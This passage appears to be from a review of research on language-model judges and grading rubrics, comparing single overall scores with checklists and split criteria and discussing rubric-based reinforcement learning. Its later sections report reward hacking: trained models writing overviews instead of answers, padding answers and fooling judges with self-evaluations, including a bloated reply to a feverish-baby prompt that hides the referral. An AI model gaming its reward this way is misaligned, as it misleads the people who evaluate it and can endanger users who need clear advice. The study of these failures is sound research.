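- Criteria decomposition. A model, o4-mini, turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. Each subcriterion has its own graded scale and a weight.
- Metaprompting. A model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- DSPy prompt optimisation. Software searches for the wording that gives the lowest error on synthetic examples.

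The researchers tested five judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE has 235 school essays with expert scores from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people each decided whether a reply complied, giving it a total from 0 to 3. BioTAQ has 48 answers to biology questions, each with 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, with expert scores from 0 to 6.

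The measure is normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human one as a share of the scale. On the essays, an error of 0.13 is about two thirds of a level. Each cell gives the error with the single rubric and then with the split method:

| Judge | PERSUADE, single / decomposition | HarmBench, single / decomposition | BioTAQ, single / list of items | TwistDNA, single / list of items |
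|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |

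Criteria decomposition had the higher error in all ten comparisons, though the difference was negligible with GPT-4.1 on the essays. The list of items was worse for every judge on TwistDNA and gave mixed results on BioTAQ.

Metaprompting came close to the single rubric on the essays (0.125 to 0.152) but failed on HarmBench (0.436 to 0.524). DSPy's errors on the essays ranged from 0.137 to 0.333. The optimised essay prompt in the report uses a scale of 1 to 4, while the experts used 1 to 6, which may explain some of that error.

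Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and report as their main result that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction comes from changing the judge and doesn't measure the effect of splitting, because the baselines were weaker models with the same single-rubric prompt. Prometheus 1, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for grading, had an error of 0.346 on HarmBench, and GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 0.129 on TwistDNA. Criteria decomposition also had a lower error than Prometheus on HarmBench with four of the five judges, by 11 to 17 points.

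The report also compares its judges with non-expert human graders. Three graders had an average error of 0.159 on a sample of the essays, and three others had an average error of 0.187 on BioTAQ. Both were higher than GPT-4.1's errors with a single rubric. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 per human grader and 19 cents with GPT-4.1.

### Graded subcriteria with fitted weights

RAND's criteria decomposition has little in common with a list of yes-or-no criteria. The tree it prints for the essays has only four subcriteria, and each has its own scale from 1 to 6:

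| Subcriterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.49 |
| Critical thinking and point of view | 0.28 |
| Use of evidence and support | 0.15 |
| Language use and mechanics | 0.08 |

A judge that scores "critical thinking" from 1 to 6 still has to weigh many things at once. The tree replaces one overall judgement with four slightly narrower ones and gives each a fixed weight.

A second problem is that an algorithm fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples. For each example, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer meant to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept it only if o4-mini gave it that score. An expert then corrected any labels that looked wrong. The weights therefore largely reflect language models' standards for a 3 or a 5. In trial runs on the synthetic essays, trees with two criteria and three subcriteria each had errors of 0.090 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.110 with Claude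 3.5 Haiku. On the real essays, the decomposition method's errors were 0.142 and 0.180. Real essays may be harder to grade, but Dev and colleagues also suspect that the method fits the synthetic data too closely.

Decomposition did worst on HarmBench, probably because a weighted average of graded subcriteria can give partial credit to replies that the HarmBench rubric rules out. Under that rubric, a refusal scores 0, and a harmful reply that doesn't do what the user asked doesn't count.

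On BioTAQ, the list of items, which is the method that resembles independent yes-or-no criteria, had an average error of 0.146 over the five judges, compared with 0.168 for the single rubric. Nearly all of that gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other four judges averaged about 0.144 with either method; the two smaller models improved, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for all five judges, and the researchers did not test the two methods directly against each other.

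The RAND study compared yes-or-no criteria with a single overall score on 48 biology answers and 70 agent records. Both methods used the same judges, rubrics and human scores. The yes-or-no criteria used more computation but gave no general advantage. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because of their cost and because their scores are harder to reproduce.

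### Hundreds of calls against one

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, gave the split method far more computation than the overall judgement. SESSE also doesn't need anyone to write criteria, because it derives them from the judge's own mistakes:

1. The judge reasons about 1,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and picks the better answer in each.
2. Where it picked wrongly, it writes questions with a condition attached. One might ask which answer refuses more clearly if the request is dangerous.
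3. Software groups the questions into 25 clusters and keeps up to ten varied questions from each.
4. For a new pair, the judge selects the relevant clusters and answers each question with "A", "B" or "not applicable". The majority wins.

The researchers tested SESSE on another 1,000 pairs. Their accuracy figures leave out pairs on which its votes tied. The last two columns below count every pair and treat a tie as half right:

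| Judge | Overall, without ties | SESSE, without ties | Tied pairs | Overall, all pairs | SESSE, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.945 | 0.933 | 3.5% | 0.936 | 0.918 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.880 | 0.820 | 2.6% | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.698 | 0.663 | 21.3% | 0.691 | 0.628 |

SESSE did worse than the overall judge with all three models, although the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to rule out chance when ties were excluded. At ten questions per cluster, SESSE needed about 282 calls per pair instead of one, and it used 1,985 human labels that the overall judge did not use. Both differences should have favoured SESSE, so its worse results are stronger evidence against its kind of splitting than a small deficit under equal conditions would be.

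Lee and colleagues recommend the method for its record of votes, which shows where a verdict came from. The method's effect on accuracy varied by subject. On requests that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, because some questions were explicitly about refusal. On safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, its accuracy fell by about 27% of its earlier value, because the judge applied safety questions where they didn't apply. The method also can't check whether code runs or a whole derivation is correct, and the researchers attribute most of the losses on reasoning and code to this.

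### Criteria that tell the judge more

In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), the split method has an advantage in information. The study used four levels of specificity on HealthBench:

- No criteria, with one score for the whole answer.
- Five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness.
- Thirty-seven criteria that many medical questions share.
- The criteria that physicians wrote for the individual question.

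Qwen models judged answers one criterion at a time and were tested on how often they scored a good answer above a bad one. They did so most often with the question-specific criteria. The general criteria shared across questions also worked better than none, but they produced many ties because both answers met them.

The bad answers make this an easy test for specific criteria. A model produced them by answering each question while following criteria written for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer can be accurate and well written but not address the user's problem, so it passes general criteria and fails specific ones almost by design. A weak answer from an ordinary medical chatbot would usually address the right problem.

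The judge without criteria also lacked the physicians' knowledge of what a good answer needs, so the experiment measures the combined effect of having that knowledge and scoring each criterion separately. Giving the overall judge the physicians' list and asking for one score would have separated the two effects.

Scores depend heavily on who or what writes the criteria. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write criteria for 300 HealthBench questions and compared the resulting scores with those from the physicians' criteria. When the model was given no examples, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426, and the average score was −0.035 with the model's criteria and 0.366 with the physicians'. Giving the model physicians' criteria for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.545. A benchmark with automatically written criteria can therefore rank answers quite differently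 from one with expert criteria, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Calibrating split scores on human ones

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains for a split method. In its system, RULERS, a model first turns the rubric into a checklist, in practice 20 items, which stays the same for every text. The judge then scores all items in one call as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence such as a sentence from the text. Software checks that the quotations appear in the text. Finally, a regression uses 200 texts that people have already graded to convert the results into a score on the human scale.

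The researchers tested four judges on two collections of essays (ASAP 2.0 and DREsS), one of summaries (SummHF) and one of sentences generated from data (WebNLG). RULERS agreed most closely with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and collection. But the comparison doesn't meet the fourth condition, because only RULERS had the help of the 200 graded texts.

Hong and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-4o-mini, in which the other methods' scores went through the same calibration. These are the quadratic weighted kappas with human scores:

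| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| CheckEval | 0.463 | 0.274 | 0.105 | 0.562 |
| CheckEval, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.328 | 0.582 |
| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone closes a third to just over half of the gap between one overall score and RULERS. The rest of the gap is small enough to be mostly noise on summaries and generated sentences, but RULERS still leads clearly on the two essay collections, by 0.17 and 0.18.

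Part of that lead may still come from the human scores. The regression can only stretch, shift or bend the overall judge's single score, but with RULERS it has several trait scores and other signals, so it can also estimate how much each trait matters to the graders. Testing a judge that gives one graded score per trait, with all of those scores passed to the regression, would show whether the 20 narrow items are necessary, but Hong and colleagues didn't run that test.

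The evidence requirement seems to add little to agreement with human graders. Removing it lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05, about the same size as the standard errors. But the requirement makes the scores easier for a person to check. RULERS used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many tokens as asking for one overall score.

The same table contains what may be the fairest comparison of yes-or-no questions with a single score. Both calibrated methods used the same judge, the same 200 graded texts and the same human targets, and CheckEval, the yes-or-no method, used a moderate number of tokens. With calibration, the two methods agreed with people about equally well. CheckEval's kappa was higher on three collections and lower on one, but no difference was larger than 0.024.

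### When a checklist helps

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, by Furuhashi and colleagues, examines when a judge needs a checklist, on the idea that one should help most where the judge is unsure. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge graded every item ten times without a checklist. If its verdicts varied by more than a set amount, it graded the item again with one. The researchers compared this selective use with using a checklist always or never.

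They tested six ways of generating checklists with eight judges, for 48 combinations. On 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations. On 250 answers from InFoBench, which humans had scored from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination.

On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. On InFoBench, no judge did best or worst without one, so the choice of checklist mattered more there than whether to have one. No method of writing checklists was consistently best. GPT-4o did best on both tests with checklists written with possible answers in mind. For example, one item asks whether the response simplifies a derivative to $4x+5$. Like the physicians' criteria, this item gives the judge information as well as a smaller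 question.

The judge in this study answered the checklist items and then gave the final verdict itself. The results therefore apply to checklists used as an aid to overall judgement. A formula that counts yeses might have done better or worse.

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement between studies. Checklists help when a requirement is explicit and the judge might otherwise overlook it, as with refusals in SESSE or instructions in LLMBar. They hurt when the parts depend on one another, as in HarmBench's scale or a long derivation. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's study to argue that decomposition can also hurt when judging completeness. In that study, however, the harm came from splitting the candidate answer, and splitting the reference answer worked best.

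The evidence on weaker judges is less consistent. On BioTAQ, the three smaller models gained from the list of items and the two larger ones didn't. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with people more when it used CheckEval than when it gave one overall score on three of four collections, with kappa on ASAP 2.0 rising from 0.197 to 0.317. But SESSE reduced accuracy more for the two weaker judges than for the strongest one, and Qwen2-VL-7B's best accuracy stayed at 66.3% when it was given questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

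One possible explanation is that a weak judge benefits when each item is easy to check. In BioTAQ, each item is something an answer must contain. In SESSE, the judge must decide whether each question applies and then which of two answers is better in that respect. Splitting a hard judgement into many questions that are almost as hard gives a weak judge more chances to make mistakes.

### Human totals and human impressions

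How human graders produce their scores can also determine which method looks better. The experts who graded PERSUADE read each essay, filled in an analytical form and then gave one holistic score. In BioTAQ, each rubric item is worth one point, so the human score is a count of points. A judge that adds up items therefore follows the human procedure on BioTAQ but not on PERSUADE, and splitting did relatively better on BioTAQ.

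*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) describes a similar case in grading students' answers in economics and medical education. The raters never gave an overall score, so the human total is the sum of their ratings on each criterion. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a language model did not lower agreement within the group, and the best model also agreed well with people on the total. The paper still recommends checking a judge against human ratings for each task and criterion, because the best set-up varied.

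Without calibration, CheckEval beat one overall score with three of the four judges on WebNLG but lost with all four on DREsS. Both use the sum of three human ratings as the target, so the format of the target doesn't explain all the differences in results.

Human overall scores can also be a poor standard. On InFoBench, agreement between expert graders was only 0.353 for easy instructions and 0.519 for hard ones. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to see which items moved scores away from human scores. They reviewed a sample of those items by hand and found more than 85% consistent and usable, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The graders apparently didn't apply such human-written criteria when they gave an overall score. If so, a judge that follows a sensible checklist exactly will disagree with them, and the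 disagreement doesn't show that the judge is wrong.

### Consistency without accuracy

The strongest results in favour of splitting scores concern agreement between judges. For their benchmark Prosa, Malaquias Jr. et al. had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4 grade 16 models' answers to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With one method, the judge read a checklist for the task and gave a single score from 1 to 10. With the other, it answered yes or no on about 13 criteria in one call, and the score was the share of yes answers.

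| | One score from 1 to 10 | Yes-or-no criteria | Criteria after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the same rank under the two judges that differ most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average rank correlation between judges | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average gap between neighbouring models, in points out of 100 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |

This is one of the better controlled comparisons because both sides used the same judges, a checklist and one call. The increase from 7 to 14 matching ranks is large, although the rankings were already nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.986.

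The step from 14 to 16 is weaker evidence. The researchers removed 35% of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed, those that the two best models failed while the worst passed, and those on which GPT-4.1's verdict changed between runs. Most of these filters relied on the same three judges and 16 models that then produced the perfect agreement. The gap between models widened largely because scores were averaged over fewer criteria. Removing 35% of the criteria would have widened every gap by 54% if those criteria had not separated the models at all, and the actual increase was 47%.

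No person graded the answers in Prosa, so it measures reliability but not validity. The judges may agree partly because they all apply one model's idea of a good answer. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three sample answers, including one of its own, and it came first in the final ranking. Under the single score, Gemini 3 Flash had put Gemini 3 Pro first. Human scores would be needed to tell whether the criteria corrected that judge's preference for its own model family or imposed GPT-5.2's preferences on all three judges.

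In one experiment, Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) measured how well judges agreed with each other and with people. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and replies from Topical-Chat. Han and Kim first had a model split each rubric into sub-criteria, except on HealthBench, which already had suitable ones. Judges still gave one score for each quality, so this step changed only the rubric's format. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench.

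Next, they found the sub-criteria on which judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly. On SummEval, this raised alpha by 0.069 compared with the original rubric. Agreement with the human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other sub-criteria raised agreement between judges much less, but tau was slightly higher, at 0.516 compared with 0.494. On the other two collections, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

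The rewriting could show where judges read a criterion differently, but it used no human scores, so the model could not determine which reading the human graders had in mind.

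## What a list of criteria leaves out

Scoring by criteria assumes that verdicts on the parts of an answer are enough to determine how good the whole is. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of a checklist, under which an answer is acceptable "if and only if" it gets a yes on every item. Chen and colleagues similarly define a rubric as a set of mutually independent criteria.

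In symbols, if $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the verdicts and $q$ is the quality of the answer, the assumption is that some formula $f$ satisfies

$$q = f(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

A weighted sum is one possible $f$. If it ranks two answers wrongly, another formula may rank them correctly. But if a good answer and a bad one get the same verdict on every criterion, every formula gives them the same score. The designer then has to add a criterion or have someone judge each answer as a whole.

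### Four answers that score too well

Suppose the task is to prove that $\sqrt{8}$ is irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction of whole numbers. A candidate assumes that $\sqrt{8} = p/q$ in lowest terms, squares both sides to get $p^2 = 8q^2$, and notes that 8 divides $p^2$. It concludes that 8 divides $p$, shows in the same way that 8 divides $q$, and concludes that the fraction was not in lowest terms. The step from $p^2$ to $p$ is wrong, because 8 divides $4^2 = 16$ but not 4. The same argument would show that $\sqrt{4}$ is irrational, although it equals 2.

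If nine criteria cover the set-up, the algebra and the conclusion, and a tenth covers that inference, this worthless proof scores 0.9. Making the tenth criterion mandatory, as KWBench does with its most important requirements, lowers the score to zero, but this works only if the designer foresaw the error. The criterion "Every step follows from the ones before it" would cover errors nobody foresaw, but the judge has to read the whole proof to apply it.

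Suppose an answer about the Thirteenth Amendment states that the House passed it on 31 January 1865 and, three paragraphs later, that the House never passed it. The answer still literally meets the criterion "States that the House passed the amendment on 31 January 1865". Adding "and does not contradict this elsewhere" to the criterion solves the problem for that fact. But to find any contradiction in a text, a judge would have to compare all its claims with one another. A text with 46 claims, about the average for Vicuna's biographies in the FActScore study, contains 1,035 pairs. Checking each claim against a reference is quicker, but if the reference doesn't cover a point, two incompatible claims about it may both look plausible.

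Conflicting advice is harder to detect because each piece can be sound. Suppose someone asks what to do with $5,000 of savings, and the rubric has one criterion for advice to pay down credit-card debt and another for advice to set up an emergency fund.

| Advice | Debt | Emergency fund | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all $5,000 towards the debt, and keep all $5,000 in reserve | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
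| Put $4,000 towards the debt and keep $1,000 in reserve | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Put all $5,000 towards the debt | Yes | No | 0.5 |

Nobody can follow the advice in the top row, yet it scores as well as the sensible plan below it and better than the simple one at the bottom. No formula for combining the two criteria can separate the top two rows. A third criterion can, such as "the recommended amounts add up to no more than $5,000". The designer can think to include it because the two recommendations predictably compete for the same money.

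An essay can also have every required part and still not work as a whole. A rubric for an essay on banning cars from city centres might require a thesis, two arguments, an objection, a reply and a conclusion. If one essay replies to the objection it raised and another replies to a different objection, both meet every criterion. Adding the criterion "the reply answers the objection" would separate them. Other merits are impossible to list in advance, such as an opening anecdote that takes on a new meaning by the end. The criterion "the parts form a coherent whole" would cover them, but it requires an overall judgement, even though the answer is yes or no.

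### Faults in real rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in rubrics that people use. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated by language models, and produced 255 annotations. They revised their categories after each of four rounds, until new rubrics showed no new kinds of fault. The final list has eight kinds of fault in three groups. Reliability faults make judges disagree, content validity faults make a rubric measure the wrong thing, and consequential validity faults make its scores less useful.

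The examples below are adapted from the paper, and the last two columns show the share of rubrics with each fault.

| Group | Fault | Example | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective: vague terms without explanation | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 53% | 87% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic: several requirements in one item | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging | 26% | 60% |
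| Reliability | Ungrounded: no information to check against | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no totals supplied | 42% | 47% |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid: demands nobody asked for | A haiku must have five academic citations | 63% | 20% |
| Content validity | Missing criteria: a requirement left out | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 47% | 37% |
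| Consequential validity | Hackable: padding earns full marks | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0% | 13% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal: nearly every answer passes | A database query must be "helpful" and have an appropriate tone | 21% | 40% |
| Consequential validity | Redundant: the same thing counted twice | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" | 26% | 23% |

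People tended to write precise criteria that were too strict, while models tended to write broad ones that were too vague. The percentages are based on only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so a single rubric changes them by 3 to 5 points. Two of the three generated collections consist of general principles or short narratives rather than checklists, which may explain why so many generated rubrics combine several requirements.

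The experts agreed with one another on 87% of labels in the last round, with an average kappa of 0.64. Judges were slightly more likely to disagree with people about which of two answers was better when the rubric had more faults (correlation 0.16).

Qi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to find the faults in 50 other rubrics. The table shows the highest F1 that either model achieved, whether from a single run or a majority vote of five runs. The last column shows the F1 a checker would get by reporting the fault in every rubric, calculated from the experts' labels for 48 of the rubrics.

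| Fault | Best model | Reporting it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Non-atomic | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Missing criteria | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Low signal | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Redundant | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Qi and colleagues give the best result as 0.86 in the abstract of a shorter conference version. That matches GPT-5.2's score for finding subjective wording in a single run, but reporting the fault every time would score almost as well. The models were more useful for finding rigid, missing and redundant criteria.

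They found none of the hackable rubrics. There were only four, so this result is imprecise, but one published case shows what a model can miss. A user wanted to save contacts from a file into a database. The rubric asked for step-by-step guidance, reasons for each step and a style suited to beginners, but did not require the code to work. The model described the rubric as vague and incomplete, but did not identify that a polished answer with broken code could earn full marks.

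### Training a model on its score

Such faults may do little harm when a rubric is used only to measure answers that weren't written to satisfy it. Good writers tend to do well on most criteria at once, and in Schipolowski and Böhme's study of German schoolchildren, the sum of 14 criteria measured the same ability as an overall score. The faults can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge gives each a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore favours anything that earns more yeses, including combinations that ordinary writers rarely produce.

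Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, language models used a reference answer to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers, either by giving a verdict on each criterion, which went into a weighted sum, or by reading the whole list and giving one score from 1 to 10. The best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, relative to training on scores a judge gave without criteria.

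A separate experiment compared rubrics with similarity to a reference. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when it gave its single score | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| Criteria drafted without a reference | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
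| Criteria drafted from a reference | 35.9% |

Criteria drafted from the reference worked better than either the reference alone or criteria drafted without it, which worked about equally well. This is good evidence for giving the judge criteria, but it doesn't show that separate verdicts help, because the judge gave one overall score in every row. In the main experiments, the single score based on the whole list did better overall than the weighted sum.

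GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models on HealthBench, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly. That can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are multiple choice.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* judged each criterion separately. A model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The same model then scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, with help from short programs for things like word counts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. They also tried the same judge with nearly the same prompt but no checklist, and trained another copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's answers.

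| Training | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Imitating a larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Overall scores from the judge | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist scores from the judge | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist was the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks in the study. It also used more computation than the overall score, because the judge scored each item 25 times. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, which favours a model trained on checklists. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness. On that benchmark, training with a conventional reward model, which outputs one number for each answer, worked much better than training with the checklist.

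### Answers that score higher and get worse

In early runs of the checklist study, some models learned to write an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two causes of reward hacking. The judge may wrongly mark criteria as met, or the criteria may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

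With the weak judge, the trained model increasingly got credit it didn't deserve. Of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met for the medical model, all three panel members rejected 39% at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A language model sorted 53,447 such errors into three types. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), treated something as stated when the answer only implied it (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

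A better judge did not solve the problem of missing criteria. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same strength preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
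| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that were met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that were met fell by two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation from single training runs.

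In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the damage appears late in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers every 20 steps. The scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the scores Claude gave fell about 22 points from their peak.

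### The feverish baby

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up separate verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers did not use in training, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

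One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be hidden in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much the weighted sum changed:

| Edit | Change in reward, in points |
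|---|---|
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A model could therefore score higher by deleting the crucial advice and adding one more medical term. Length alone was not the cause, since a version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

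Training the same model to imitate the ready-made answers that came with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above its starting point, and gave about as much coverage as the best reward-based method. But the model's accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that imitating expert answers gave 20.4% on HealthBench, below every reward they tried. The results of imitation probably depend heavily on the quality of the answers.

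The harm also varied by subject. A similar measure of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that models may work new material into a piece of writing instead of tacking it on.

Appropriateness is also scored with criteria, so the study does not show that criteria can't be used to identify a bad answer. The physicians' criteria revealed the problem because they covered whether the main decision was right and easy to find.

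### Negative criteria

If rubrics mostly reward adding things, criteria that penalise faults are an obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is weak so far. Gunjal and colleagues trained with and without "pitfall" criteria in their rubrics, and the HealthBench score was 37.2% both times. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. One published example penalises an answer that "does not mention" the risks of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too quickly. An answer avoids that penalty by adding a sentence, so the criterion rewards extra content just as a positive one would.

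*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested "failure clauses". The judge assesses criteria in groups, and each group has a clause that cancels all its credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, the clauses meant that the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. After training, appropriateness was 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference small enough that it could be variation between runs.

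### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed list gives the model a fixed target, so several methods change the list during training. The simplest is Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. With half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test.

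Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science test, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so keeping the version from that point would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. Finding the peak requires a second judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that takes fewer resources. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

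*RuACT* (2026) deals with criteria that have stopped teaching the model anything. It uses a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the average for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the algorithm makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of $A_i$. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, every sampled answer met the criterion in 35.69% of verdict sets and none did in 25.19%, so 60.88% of the sets provided no training signal.

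RuACT splits a criterion that every answer meets into finer ones, which share its weight. When no answer meets a criterion, the method shows it to a copy of the model, whose predictions then guide training. The average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks was 56.52% with ordinary training, 57.34% with splitting alone, and 59.12% with both techniques. All four benchmarks use criteria, so these results give little evidence about qualities that criteria miss. In a separate check, rewards from the split criteria agreed with an independent judge's view of quality 60.77% of the time, compared with 57.74% for rewards from the original criteria.

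*MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria in response to the trained model's errors while keeping their original intent. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs exploitable criteria before training starts, so it could work alongside any of these methods.

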